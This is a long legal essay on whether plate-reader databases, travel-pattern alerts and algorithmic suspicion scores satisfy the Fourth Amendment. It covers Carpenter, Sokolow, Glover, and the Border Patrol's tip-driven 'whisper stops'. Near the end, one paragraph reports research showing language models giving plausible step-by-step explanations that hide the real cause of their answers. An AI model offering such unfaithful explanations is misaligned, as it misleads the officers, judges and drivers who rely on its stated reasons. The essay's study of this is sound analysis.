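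Most judges in this line of cases reason from the single photograph. San Jose's lawyers argue in their *Reply to opposition to demurrer* (2026) that if photographing cars on public roads is not a search, then querying a database of the photographs is not one either. Kerr defends this step-by-step method, which has the advantage that an officer can apply it without counting anything. But the same argument failed in *Carpenter*, where many of the individual location points also recorded a man in public view.

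The Fifth Circuit ruled for the government in *United States v. Porter* (2026), three months before *Chatrie*. An officer in Gautier, Mississippi, received an automatic alert that a camera had read a plate linked to Elijah Porter, whom police wanted for aggravated assault. He stopped the car and found a pistol fitted with a device that turned it into a machine gun. Judge Jerry Smith held that using the plate readers was not a search of Porter. The city had at most ten of them, and they could not follow him off the road. Smith noted that cameras had also read the plate earlier that day and the day before, and the officer had lost the car in heavy traffic both times. This is good evidence that ten cameras are poor at following a car live, but much weaker evidence about how well a larger network can reconstruct where a car has been. Smith accepted that plate readers allow such reconstruction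 to some degree.

Judge Virginia Phillips of the federal trial court in Los Angeles reached the same result in September 2026, after *Chatrie*. Police investigating two kidnappings had searched the Flock cameras of Culver City and Carson and got four photographs from each. In Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026), Kerr quotes her conclusion that the photographs were far from an "all-encompassing record" of the defendant's whereabouts. Phillips found no sign that police could have recreated his complete routes, even with other sources. Kerr called her decision the first he knew of on Flock cameras since *Chatrie*, and he thinks there is good reason to expect *Chatrie* to make courts rethink plate readers.

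Phillips's ruling and Hill's can both be right, because eight photographs obtained to solve two kidnappings differ from a month of a stranger's travel. Judge Bill Lewis, in Alabama, disagreed with Hill outright. In November 2026 he refused to suppress plate evidence against a defendant accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Hill had warned that plate readers could multiply until they resembled "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city". Lewis answered that a court must rule on the facts and may not speculate about what Flock will be able to do. He described each reading as a snapshot, and wrote that a person "must actively pass by one of the cameras" before the system collects anything.

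His first point is fair against the drones, but it does not address the 50 sightings that Alaniz retrieved. The second is weaker. R Street counts more than 120,000 Flock cameras in the United States, and a driver who has to get to work can do little to avoid them. Roberts rejected a similar argument about phones in *Carpenter*.

In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a robbery case in the Northern District of Ohio, Judge J. Philip Calabrese admitted the evidence but called the question "close and difficult."

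### State courts

Massachusetts's highest court took a middle position in *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020). Police who suspected a man of dealing heroin had checked when his car crossed the two road bridges to Cape Cod, using two and a half months of records from four cameras. The court held that this was not a search, because the cameras showed only that he had come and gone. But it adopted the mosaic theory and warned, as quoted by Privacy SOS, that "with enough cameras in enough locations" the historic data would invade a reasonable expectation of privacy.

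The Massachusetts justices thought that the location of cameras matters as well as their number, since a plate reader near a home or a place of worship reveals more than one on an interstate. By that reasoning, Kyle's case would have been weaker in Massachusetts than the number of her sightings suggests, because a trip across several states mostly produces highway readings. The home-care worker's eleven readings also come from the road, but if one of the cameras were near her brother's rehabilitation clinic, that reading would matter more than the other ten.

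An Oklahoma state court had already suppressed plate-reader evidence on other grounds. In September 2024, the McClain County court cited a state ban on the technology in *State v. Ifabiyi*, according to a legislator's press release, *Gann Highlights Suppression of License Plate Scanner Evidence by State Court* (Oklahoma House of Representatives, 2024). A judge applying such a ban does not have to decide how many sightings make a mosaic, but state law does not ordinarily keep evidence out of a federal trial such as Kyle's.

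Tokson, a law professor, reads the recent federal and state cases as an indication that plate readers are unconstitutional. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) describes the same litigation as almost uniformly unsuccessful, and points out that a California judge dismissed the San Jose suit the day after Hill ruled. Reason is clearly right that most rulings have gone against the challengers. Tokson's reading is better as a forecast, since most of those rulings came before *Chatrie*. Political decisions may limit plate readers sooner than the courts do, because more than 80 cities have canceled their plate-reader contracts or let them lapse.

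### The pending appeals

Hill's ruling does not bind other judges, and a spokesperson for Flock told Smalley that the company expected an appeal to overturn it. When MacLean and Zwillinger wrote on October 8, 2026, three federal appeals courts were already considering plate-reader cases, including the Norfolk residents' appeal in the Fourth Circuit.

The Fifth Circuit case is *United States v. Brownlee*. A panel there must normally follow earlier panels' decisions, so *Porter* is an obstacle for the defendant unless the judges think *Chatrie* has changed the law. Porter himself had until July 15, 2026, to ask the Supreme Court for review, under an extension recorded in the docket for his application, *Porter v. United States* (2026).

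The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, is considering an appeal in *Scholl v. Illinois State Police*, a civil suit by two Chicago residents, Stephanie Scholl and Frank Bednarz. Judge Martha Pacold had ruled against them, and CWB Chicago, a local news site, quotes her view that scanning a plate "does not trigger Fourth Amendment scrutiny". They are asking for more than Hill gave Kyle. In Liberty Justice Center's *Appellants reply brief*, their lawyers argue that collecting and storing the data is itself a search, because it builds a record of the movements of every resident of Cook County. The Eleventh Circuit, whose rulings bind Judge Lewis, heard argument on plate readers in *United States v. Slaybaugh* in July 2026 and had not ruled by mid-September.

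### When no officer types in a plate

Suppose Tulsa County bought a program that ran Alaniz's search on every out-of-state plate its cameras read. The program would alert a deputy whenever a month of sightings showed a quick round trip to the California border. No officer would choose a car or type in a plate.

The Scholl plaintiffs would say that police searched every driver when the cameras stored the readings, before the program ran. That answer is simple and protects people whom no program ever flags. But it would make every plate reader unlawful without a warrant, even one that police use only to find stolen cars, so courts are unlikely to accept it soon.

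Alternatively, the search may happen when the program goes through the records. The Fifth Circuit took this view of phone data when it banned geofence warrants. But it held in *Porter* that drivers have no protected interest in plate readings, so the two rulings together would not restrict the Tulsa program. Hill's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion on the second step. She objected to a tool that is "not targeted on a single individual" and collects information about everyone, and a program that examines every car fits that description better than Alaniz's query did. It would be strange to require a warrant for a deputy to look up one stranger's month of travel but not to have a computer look up everybody's.

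Still, Hill held only that a deputy acted unlawfully by retrieving one woman's records. The narrowest way to extend that to software is that police search a driver when an alert shows an officer her travel history. Kagan's opinion in *Chatrie* supports this, since she placed the search at the point where police acquired the data. On this reading, only flagged drivers have a claim, however many others the program examined.

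The result would then depend largely on how a department set up the system. If Flock ran the program on its own computers and sent the deputy only the alerts, the arrangement would resemble Google's first pass through its accounts, and police would never acquire the records of drivers who weren't flagged. If the county downloaded the region's readings and ran the program itself, police would arguably have acquired everyone's records. Both setups would flag the same drivers, and it is hard to see why those drivers' rights should differ between them.

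An alert could also show only a plate and a score. The deputy would know that a program had rated the car's travel suspicious, but not where the car had been. The driver could cite Roberts's remark in *Carpenter* that police do not avoid a search by drawing an inference from the data. If the deputy then opened the travel history to see the reason for the score, he would be doing what Alaniz did, and under Hill's ruling he would need a warrant. His only ground for one would be a score computed from the records he wanted to see. Under the argument in the Harvard Law Review note on drug-sniffing dogs, that score would justify a warrant if the program were accurate enough and a magistrate checked it first, but Hill's opinion gives little reason to think she would agree.

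Judges may not notice the difference between this kind of alert and the kind in *Porter*. In *License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant*, Wheeler, a former police crime analyst, distinguishes live flags from searches of past locations.

A live flag compares one new reading with a list of wanted plates and needs no history of anyone else. A pattern alert reaches the officer's phone in the same way, but the program must search weeks of everyone's readings to produce it. A court that approves "alerts" because of *Porter*, where police already had a warrant for the man's arrest, could unintentionally approve both. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) advises its members to find out whether an agency's software can search for "patterns of behavior" or run "convoy analysis", which looks for cars that travel together, because such uses may amount to searches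 without suspicion.

Ordinary searches already return photographs of cars whose owners nobody suspects. In a Virginia case, *United States v. Martin*, an officer searched Flock by a car's description and got 2,500 photographs, the most the system shows for one search. Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn't Enough* reports that he went through them by hand and found two of the suspect's car. The search intruded very little on the privacy of the other cars' owners, since he saw one picture at a time and had no interest in them. A program that links the pictures into travel histories would intrude much more, even if no officer looked at the photographs.

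Automation would also make an unlawful search harder to prove. Kyle could show that Alaniz had no grounds because Alaniz had typed his reasons for the search, and Hill could compare them with what Alaniz knew at the time. When a program runs every night, no officer enters a reason, so a defense lawyer has nothing to compare unless the department records what the program examined and why it chose a car.

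The home-care worker's position therefore depends on what the patrol officer saw. If the alert listed her eleven readings for each Thursday, a judge who followed Hill could find that the officer searched her when the list appeared on his screen, and could suppress anything he found after stopping her because of it. If the alert gave only her plate and a score, she would need a judge who would go further than Hill did. Under Phillips's or Lewis's reasoning, she would probably lose either way and would have to argue instead that the score did not justify the stop.

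## Profiles and the requirement of individualized suspicion: United States v. Sokolow and after

Police stopped people who fitted a pattern long before they had software to score anyone. From 1974 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) trained officers to spot smugglers in airports with a "drug courier profile", a loose set of traits such as paying cash, making a short trip to a city known for drugs and checking no luggage. Travelers whom the agents stopped argued that resembling a courier is no reason to suspect a particular person, and the home-care worker would have to make the same argument about her score.

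### The drug courier profile

In *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), a DEA agent in Atlanta watched Reid arrive from Fort Lauderdale, a source city for cocaine. Reid had landed early in the morning, when the agent thought few police would be about, and had checked no bags. He walked ahead of another man and occasionally looked back at him, as if to hide that they were together. The U.S. Supreme Court held that these facts did not amount to reasonable suspicion. Only the backward glances concerned Reid's own conduct, and the other facts described "a very large category of presumably innocent travelers".

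Nine years later the Court reached the opposite result in *United States v. Sokolow*. In July 1984 Andrew Sokolow paid $2,100 for two round-trip tickets from Honolulu to Miami, peeling the money off a roll of $20 bills that seemed to hold about $4,000. He was about 25, wore a black jumpsuit and gold jewelry, seemed nervous and checked none of his bags. He gave his name as Andrew Kray, but the phone number he left was listed to a Karl Herman. He spent 48 hours in Miami, although the round-trip flight takes 20 hours. When he returned, DEA agents met him on the sidewalk outside the Honolulu airport and took him by the arm. They later found 1,063 grams of cocaine in his luggage.

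The federal appeals court in California had thrown out the conviction under its own test, which required at least one fact that pointed to ongoing crime, such as an alias or evasive movement. Traits that couriers share with the public counted only alongside such a fact, and only if the government offered "empirical documentation" that the combination did not describe many innocent people. If that test had survived, a police department defending an alert today would have to produce figures on how many innocent drivers its software flags.

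The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the test by seven votes to two. Chief Justice William Rehnquist thought it complicated a simple idea. A judge should look at the whole picture and ask how much suspicion attaches to each act, even if the act is lawful. Rehnquist conceded that each fact about Sokolow was consistent with innocent travel, but found that together they amounted to reasonable suspicion. He used common sense, without data, to judge how unusual they were. He wrote that few vacationers carry thousands of dollars in twenties, and that "surely few residents of Honolulu" would fly for 20 hours to spend two days in Miami in July.

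Sokolow also argued that the agents had simply matched him to the profile. One had testified that his behavior "had all the classic aspects of a drug courier". Rehnquist answered that an agent must state the factors behind his suspicion, and that those factors keep their weight even if they also appear in a profile. He did not say that matching the profile adds weight. On that reasoning, a judge should set aside the home-care worker's score and look at what produced it. A score alone would fail under *Sokolow*, as it does under *Terry*.

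If the alert listed her trips, the outcome is less certain. A judge reasoning as Rehnquist did in Sokolow could write that surely few people drive 180 miles each way, every second Thursday, to stay ninety minutes. But she did not use a false name or a roll of cash, and the alert includes nothing she did in front of an officer. Many people with sick relatives or second jobs make long, regular drives, so her case is closer to Reid's.

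Justice Marshall, dissenting with Justice Brennan, thought that applying a formula mechanically would dull an officer's judgment and lead to more stops of innocent people than ordinary police work. He also objected that the profile had a "chameleon-like" way of adapting to whatever agents saw. Agents had variously told courts that it was suspicious for a passenger to get off the plane first, last, or in the middle. Software partly meets this second objection, because a program with fixed settings scores a car before anyone knows what is in the trunk. But a defendant can check that only if the police kept the score and the version of the program that computed it. Marshall's remark about source cities is harder to answer. He observed that agents had at one time or another called nearly every major city a source or distribution point for drugs, and the same is true of interstates.

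Bernstein (1990), in *Using the Drug Courier Profile To Fight the War on Drugs*, thought the Court reached the right result in *Sokolow* but that its reasoning could do a good deal of harm in other cases.

### Adding up innocent facts

The stop in *United States v. Arvizu* (2002) began when a magnetic sensor on a dirt road in southeastern Arizona alerted the Border Patrol to a passing vehicle. Smugglers used the route to avoid a checkpoint, and the alert came at about the time agents changed shifts. Agent Clinton Stoddard drove out and met a minivan carrying a family. The driver slowed sharply and would not look at him. The children sat with their knees high, as if their feet rested on cargo, and waved in an odd, mechanical way. The van then turned off at the last road before the checkpoint. Stoddard stopped it and found more than 100 pounds of marijuana.

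The appeals court had given most of these facts no weight because each had an innocent explanation. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this "divide-and-conquer" analysis, since facts that mean little alone may be significant when considered together.

A program that adds up dozens of weak signals resembles the reasoning approved in *Arvizu*, but there the sensor only told Stoddard where to look, and his suspicion came mostly from what he then saw. An unusual combination of facts is also not necessarily an incriminating one. As Bellovin and colleagues noted, a few location points can single out most people, so nearly everyone's travel is rare in some respect. A program that searches a million drivers' records in enough detail will always find some with a combination of habits that hardly anyone shares. The facts in *Arvizu* together suggested smuggling because smugglers have reason to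 avoid checkpoints and travel at shift changes, and they need somewhere to put the cargo.

In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), the Supreme Court held that being near people whom police suspect does not by itself give probable cause to search someone. Officers had a warrant to search a tavern in Aurora, Illinois, and its bartender for heroin. They also frisked the dozen or so customers and found heroin wrapped in tinfoil in a cigarette pack on one of them, Ventura Ybarra. The Court ruled for Ybarra, six to three, because probable cause must be specific to the person searched. The officers also had no reason to think he was armed, so *Terry* did not justify the frisk.

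*Ybarra* matters for software that scores people by their associations, such as convoy analysis, which looks for cars traveling together. If a known dealer often parks near the rehabilitation clinic, the home-care worker's car will appear beside his every other week. *Ybarra* is a good argument against suspecting her on that basis alone, but a weaker one if the association looks deliberate. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine behind the back armrest of a car and arrested all three men inside. The Court upheld the front-seat passenger's arrest because people who share a car are more likely than customers in a bar to be involved in a crime together.

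### A database match in Kansas

On April 28, 2016, Mark Mehrer, a deputy sheriff in Douglas County, Kansas, ran the plate of a 1995 Chevrolet pickup through a state database and learned that its owner, Charles Glover Jr., had a revoked license. Mehrer pulled the truck over, although he had seen no traffic violation and had not checked who was driving. Glover was at the wheel. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld the stop by eight votes to one.

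Justice Thomas called it common sense that a vehicle's owner is probably its driver, and he cited studies showing that people with revoked licenses often keep driving. An officer would lose his grounds for the stop if he saw that the driver could not be the owner, for instance if the registered owner was an elderly man and the driver was a young woman. Duke Law's *Kansas v. Glover & Revoked vs. Suspended Licenses* reports Kerr's criticism that the opinion never made clear why the inference is common sense.

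*Glover* is the closest the Court has come to approving a stop based on a computer match alone. The database entry showed that one man would be committing an offense simply by driving, and the only open question was whether he was the driver. With the home-care worker's alert, police know whose car it is or can easily find out, but they have no particular reason to think anyone has committed a crime.

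Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Ginsburg, agreed with the result on narrower grounds. Kansas usually revokes a license for serious or repeated driving offenses, so the revocation suggested that Glover was willing to break driving laws. A suspension would be weaker evidence, since many states suspend licenses over unpaid fines. Kagan also thought a defendant should be able to ask how often such stops turn out to be justified. The answer could help a court judge an officer's inference, but she added that such aggregate statistics "cannot substitute for the individualized suspicion that the Fourth Amendment requires".

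Justice Sotomayor dissented alone. She thought the majority had relieved the state of its burden of proof, because Mehrer could have tried to see who was driving. She warned that police could stop people based on "large-scale data alone", which give no information about a person beyond the class he belongs to. Thomas replied in a footnote that police still need individualized suspicion that a particular citizen is committing a particular crime, and that a demographic profile would not be enough.

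This footnote does not fully answer her, because the inference Thomas accepted was itself a generalization about truck owners. Every officer relies on generalizations, including McFadden, who needed some idea of how robbers behave before he could suspect the men at the store window. The suspicion in *Glover* was individual because Mehrer applied the generalization to a fact about Glover. By that measure, the alert about the home-care worker is individual too, since all eleven readings are of her car. Her better objection comes from the other half of Thomas's sentence, which requires a particular crime.

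### One resident in ten

The Court has been less clear about generalizations that cover millions of people. In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), Border Patrol officers watching a southern California highway at night chased a car because its three occupants looked Mexican. The government argued that most people unlawfully in the border area were Mexican and that most of them left it by car. The Court rejected this reasoning because it would also cover a great deal of legitimate traffic, but it allowed apparent ancestry to count as one factor among others, such as a heavily loaded car or passengers trying to hide.

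The argument came up again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Noem v. Pedro Vasquez Perdomo* (2025). In June 2025, teams of armed and masked immigration agents began stopping people at car washes, bus stops and Home Depot parking lots around Los Angeles. Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong barred them from stopping people based only on four factors: apparent race or ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, being at a certain kind of place, and type of work. On September 8, the Supreme Court suspended her order without giving reasons. Three justices dissented.

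Of the justices who voted for the suspension, only Justice Kavanaugh explained his vote. He cited government estimates that about 2 million of the region's 20 million people were in the country unlawfully, and added that many of them speak little English, gather at certain places to find work, and take jobs that need no paperwork. He wrote that ethnicity alone could not justify a stop, but that these circumstances together could. He also stressed that a stop is brief and that anyone lawfully present may then leave.

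Justice Sotomayor replied that nearly 47 percent of the district's population identifies as Hispanic or Latino and that more than 37 percent of people in Los Angeles County speak Spanish at home. So even if everyone unlawfully present were Latino, roughly four in five Latino residents would be there lawfully. Kavanaugh's other factors would raise the odds that a person was there unlawfully, but he did not say by how much. Sotomayor thought they added little, because ethnicity and language usually go together and citizens also do low-paid work. Designers of scoring software face the same problem, because a program that counts traits that tend to occur together as separate evidence will overstate how suspicious a person is.

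She also disputed that these were brief stops for questioning. Agents had pushed Jason Gavidia, a U.S. citizen working on his car, against a fence and twisted his arm after he had told them three times that he was American.

Kerr thought the order had changed no Fourth Amendment law (*Supreme Court Lifts Injunction in Los Angeles Immigration Enforcement Case*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). He wrote that if the ban would have prevented a hundred stops, some unknown number of them would have been lawful, and a judge cannot say much about stops whose facts nobody knows yet. He favored relying on *Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), in which the Court held that a man whom police had choked could not seek a ban on chokeholds because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again. Brett argues in *Lyons, Remedies, and the Fourth Amendment in Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (2026) that Kavanaugh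 was wrong about both *Lyons* and the Fourth Amendment.

Both of Kerr's objections are weaker against software. A program applies one rule to everybody, so a judge can examine that rule in advance, which she cannot do with a hundred agents' reasons. The home-care worker can also predict that she is likely to be flagged again in two weeks, though she would have difficulty finding out about the alert at all.

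In February 2026, the trial judge in the Los Angeles case rejected the government's account of what the Supreme Court had decided and let most of the suit go on, according to Mealey's *Government's Portrayal Of High Court Ruling In LA Patrols Case Is 'False'* (2026). On October 23 Frimpong issued a new order on a much larger record. In the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Amended Order Granting in Part Stop/Arrest Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she wrote that an agent needs reasonable suspicion "particular to that person". She found that the government probably has a policy of stopping people because they look Latino, or Latino and working class. One agent had testified that his team went to a spot because a colleague's friend said there was a "high probability of aliens there". The agents had treated a probability about a place as grounds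 to suspect whoever was there.

*Federal Judge Grants Injunction Against DHS from Conducting Stops without Suspicion* (2026) quotes a term of the order that bars agents from relying only on a person's looking Latino and working class, even when they are searching for someone who fits that description. That term would matter for automated matching as well. The ruling may not last. It is preliminary, and the government has appealed, as Matthews (2026) reports in *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California*. A similar order protecting farmworkers in the Central Valley was on hold in September, according to Bennett and Barajas (2026) in *For Central Valley farmworkers, a court order brought calm*.

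### Stops that need no suspicion

Frimpong's order exempts border checkpoints, where the Supreme Court does not require suspicion of anyone. The Court noted in *United States v. Ortiz* (1975) that more than 10 million vehicles a year passed the San Clemente checkpoint. In *United States v. Martinez-Fuerte* (1976), it reasoned that agents could not study each car in such heavy traffic and that a question or two intrudes little on a driver. It let agents send some cars aside for further questions, even if they chose those cars largely because of the occupants' apparent Mexican ancestry. Under *Ortiz*, however, agents at checkpoints still need consent or probable cause to search a car.

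Later cases extended the exception beyond the border. At the Michigan checkpoint in *Sitz* (1990), police delayed 126 drivers for about 25 seconds each and arrested two for drunk driving. In *Lidster* (2004), Illinois police stopped cars near the scene of a hit-and-run one week after it happened, at about the same hour, and handed each driver a flyer. The Court upheld both checkpoints.

In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Court struck down a drug checkpoint program, six to three, even though its arrest rate was far higher than Michigan's. Indianapolis police had stopped 1,161 vehicles and made 104 arrests, about half of them for drugs. That was a rate of 9 percent, compared with under 2 percent in Michigan. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor distinguished the checkpoints that the Court had allowed. Drunk drivers pose an immediate danger to others on the road, and border checkpoints guard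 the border, but drug enforcement was too close to ordinary crime control.

A police department might argue that stopping only the cars its software flags is less intrusive than a checkpoint because it affects fewer people. *Edmond* is a strong answer if the software looks for drug couriers, because the Court struck down Indianapolis's drug checkpoints despite their efficiency. Drivers at a checkpoint can also see that police are stopping everyone, while a flagged driver is stopped alone by an officer who might not explain why. *Edmond* governs only the stop, however, not what the software does with the records beforehand.

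### Whether a score can be individualized suspicion

The Supreme Court has not ruled on a stop based on a score, so law professors have had to extend these cases. In *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion* (2015), Andrew Ferguson argued that the *Terry* standard developed around small amounts of data. Officer McFadden knew only what he could see of the men on the corner. An officer who can identify a stranger and pull up his arrests, associates and movements has many facts about that individual, and Ferguson worried that this would make the standard too easy to meet. He wanted judges to require a close link between the data and the suspected crime, and to expect police to weigh data that points toward innocence.

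The home-care worker's case shows a difficulty with that last proposal. The record that would clear her places her at a rehabilitation clinic for ninety minutes, and police would have to intrude further on her privacy and her brother's to get it.

Michael Rich's *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016) deals with programs that learn from past data to predict who is involved in crime. Such a program infers suspicion from facts, which only people used to do. Rich concluded that its prediction can never be enough on its own, because the law requires the totality of the circumstances and the program considers only the data it was given. An officer must add what he sees, including the nurse's tunic and the get-well card on the dashboard if he finds the home-care worker at a gas pump. This is sound as doctrine, but an officer who has already read "possible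 courier" on his screen may take the tunic for a cover story.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez objects to scores even when they are accurate. In *"Plausible Cause"* (2017), he argues that probable cause requires police to explain why the facts point to wrongdoing, and was never a matter of statistics. A judge can then test the explanation, think of innocent alternatives and ask whether police should be acting on such facts at all. In the past the explanation also served as a rough guarantee of accuracy, because a story that made sense was more likely to be true. Brennan-Marquez would still require it now that machine learning can produce accurate predictions that nobody can explain.

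Under his position, police would stop more innocent people if unexplained predictions are more accurate than officers' reasons. Jane Bambauer had argued in *Hassle* (2015) that the only real benefit of requiring individualized suspicion is that it limits the chance that police will stop an innocent person. She would let courts accept pattern-based methods that kept that chance low. Ric Simmons, in *Quantifying Criminal Procedure* (2016), would go further and have courts put numbers on reasonable suspicion and probable cause, so that they could compare a program's predictions with those standards. He accepts that a program would have to exclude improper factors such as race, and that police would have to combine its result with facts about the individual unless the program already took those facts into account.

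Overall, the Court's decisions fit Brennan-Marquez's theory better than Bambauer's. In *Sokolow*, the Court refused to require statistics but still required agents to state their reasons. In *Glover*, it relied on the probability that a truck's owner is driving it, which anybody can explain. Bambauer's theory better explains *Reid*, where the Court worried about how many innocent travelers the agent's reasons would cover.

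Later work has made the demand for an explanation more precise. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), distinguish rules that are too complicated to describe from rules that are easy to describe but make no apparent sense. The software might report that it flagged the home-care worker because drivers who go north on the interstate and return by back roads carry drugs more often than others. A judge can understand that rule, but cannot tell whether it reflects how couriers avoid police or merely where police have searched cars. Selbst and Barocas would also require documentation of how the developers built the model. Aziz Huq, in *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State* (2020), doubts that individual lawsuits can police the developers' choices and prefers regulation in advance together with litigation on behalf of everyone affected.

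Language models create a newer problem because they can supply a plausible explanation for almost anything. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A, which pushed the models toward choosing A on the next question. The models then justified wrong answers with step-by-step reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern. If an officer asked such a system why it had flagged the home-care worker, he could get sensible reasons that had little to do with the score, and he could repeat them in court in good faith.

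## Traffic stops prompted by travel patterns: the Border Patrol's program

An officer who stops a car because of a computer flag rarely has to justify the flag in court, because judges usually accept a minor traffic violation as enough reason for the stop. The U.S. Border Patrol, the federal agency that guards the borders between official crossings, runs a program that relies on this. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, reported for the Associated Press (AP) that the agency monitors millions of drivers, picks out those whose travel looks suspicious and asks local police to pull them over. Their evidence came from eight unnamed former officials and thousands of pages of court and government documents. Of the known programs, this one is the most similar to the alert about the home-care worker.

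### From a plate scan to a traffic stop

The program begins with plate readers that the Border Patrol has put along highways near the Mexican and Canadian borders and farther inland, around Phoenix and Detroit, often hidden in traffic barrels. A 2017 policy document from the Department of Homeland Security said the Border Patrol might hide cameras in an area while it investigated a smuggling route and would then remove them. In October 2025 an AP photographer visited the sites named in more than two dozen Arizona permit applications and found most of the equipment still there. The agency also uses readings from cameras that the DEA, local police and private companies run. For a time it could search at least 1,600 Flock cameras in 22 states, though Flock says it has paused its pilot program with the agency.

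Software turns each photograph into a plate number with a location. As the readings build up, they show a car's usual movements, which the agency calls its "pattern of life", and an algorithm flags cars whose movements look abnormal. A short trip to the border region, a rental car, a back road or a route that avoids a checkpoint can count against a driver. The Border Patrol wrote these criteria itself, and Tau and Burke could not find out how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route. The ACLU of Maine, in its outline of the program, also acknowledges outsiders know little about what agents consider suspicious or what kind of AI they use.

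A person then reviews the flag. Many Border Patrol sectors have intelligence units that analyze plate data, and an agent who thinks a car is worth stopping passes a tip to local police, often informally. The AP obtained more than 70 pages from a WhatsApp group called Northwest Highway, in which Border Patrol agents and Texas deputies traded tips about cars. Some tips were based on little more than a quick trip to the border and back. Members also shared drivers' home addresses and social media profiles.

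The local officer finds the car and waits for a violation, such as speeding, an unsignaled turn, dark window tint or an air freshener that blocks the view. After the stop, he questions the driver and tries to search the car. Officers call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops, because the traffic violation hides the real reason for the stop. A federal grant program, Operation Stonegarden, encourages local departments to take part by paying for their plate readers and for overtime spent on Border Patrol priorities. It distributed $342 million over four fiscal years, and Congress has set aside $450 million for the next four.

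One former Border Patrol official compared the program to the way agents used to work in the field, when they formed hunches about smugglers' routes, found a legal reason to stop a car and questioned the driver. The comparison holds for the stop and the questioning, but an agent beside a highway could form hunches only about the cars he saw, while the algorithm can compare every car that any of the cameras has recorded.

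U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, told the AP that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks. It said a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework" governs their use, along with federal law and the Constitution, and that the Border Patrol may legally operate anywhere in the country. CBP's legal position on the cameras is fairly strong, since most courts have upheld the collection of plate numbers on public roads. But outsiders cannot judge the policy framework, because CBP declined to explain how it uses the technology, citing national security, and its lawyers and staff told local governments in Arizona and Texas to withhold records that the AP had requested.

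### Two drivers and their money

In February 2025 Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving a pickup and trailer south to Brownsville, on the Mexican border. He worked for a small company that delivers furniture, clothes and other belongings to families in Mexico, and he was carrying packages from immigrant communities in South Carolina. In Kingsville, Texas, Officer Richard Beltran stopped him for driving 50 miles per hour in a 45 zone. The Border Patrol had asked for the stop and said the truck might contain contraband.

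Beltran used plate-reader data to question Gutierrez Lugo about his route. Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search, and Beltran and Border Patrol agents found no contraband but did find thousands of dollars in cash. His supervisor said the money came from customers who were used to paying in cash. Beltran arrested Gutierrez Lugo on suspicion of money laundering and organized crime. Prosecutors never charged him and eventually dropped their attempt to keep the money, the truck and the trailer. The company's owner estimates that he spent $20,000 on lawyers. The company's entire business was long drives to the border with a loaded trailer, which the agents had found suspicious.

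Kyle Olson's stop in Montana in May 2026 began with financial records. In September, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that the Border Patrol has units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which send local police the names of people whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. According to Gizmodo's summary of the investigation, *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, an analyst named Matthew Phelps searched restricted law enforcement databases and reported "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". He also looked at Olson's arrests and criminal history. He passed the information to a Montana Highway Patrol sergeant, who stopped Olson and gave an obstructed license plate as the reason. Officers tested Olson's blood and charged him with driving under the influence.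 After officers found marijuana in his vehicle, prosecutors added a charge of possessing it with intent to distribute.

If that charge holds up, Olson's case is evidence that such tips sometimes lead to drugs. It does not show how much the financial analysis contributed, because Phelps also had Olson's criminal record. CBP would not tell 404 Media what financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants for the information. Under *Miller*, the Constitution does not normally require a warrant for bank records. The Right to Financial Privacy Act gives bank customers some protection against federal agencies, but police can also find financial data in collections that other agencies have built. NACDL's *Challenging the Warrantless Bulk Surveillance of Money Transfer Records* describes a collection of millions of money-transfer records that hundreds of federal, state and local agencies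 have access to without any court process. Senator Ron Wyden revealed its existence in March 2022. When NACDL wrote its guide, only one published ruling on a motion to suppress had addressed the program, and only briefly. Nothing connects that collection to Olson's stop, but it would be an obvious place to look for patterns among people who are not yet suspects.

404 Media found targeting teams in two of the Border Patrol's 20 sectors, Spokane and Laredo, and CBP would not say whether there are others.

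### Alek Schott's lawsuit

More is known about Alek Schott's stop than about any other, because he sued. In March 2022 Schott, who lives in Houston, drove to Carrizo Springs, Texas, for work and stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from the border. The next morning he met a female colleague there and they drove to a business meeting. Federal agents knew about the trip, the hotel and the colleague. On his way home, Bexar County deputy Joel Babb pulled him over on Interstate 35 near San Antonio and said he had drifted over the fog line, the painted line at the road's edge.

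*Federal Jury Shatters Texas Sheriff's Illegal AI Spying Scheme* (Charles, 2026) reports that the tip had reached the deputies through the Northwest Highway chat. It came from a man Babb knew only as "Kiki" and believed worked at a Laredo fusion center, an office where agencies pool intelligence. Babb frisked Schott and questioned him about his job, the hotel, cash and drugs. Schott refused a search, so the deputies brought a drug-sniffing dog. The dog alerted, and the deputies searched the truck and found nothing illegal. They held Schott for more than an hour.

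The summary of Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026) attributes the flag to AI-powered plate readers. That may be right, but nobody has established whether software or a person noticed Schott first. Babb testified that federal agents watch travel patterns through plate scans and other surveillance technology, which fits the program the AP described. But a plate reader on a highway would not normally reveal that a man had met a woman at a hotel, so the agents must have had another source too.

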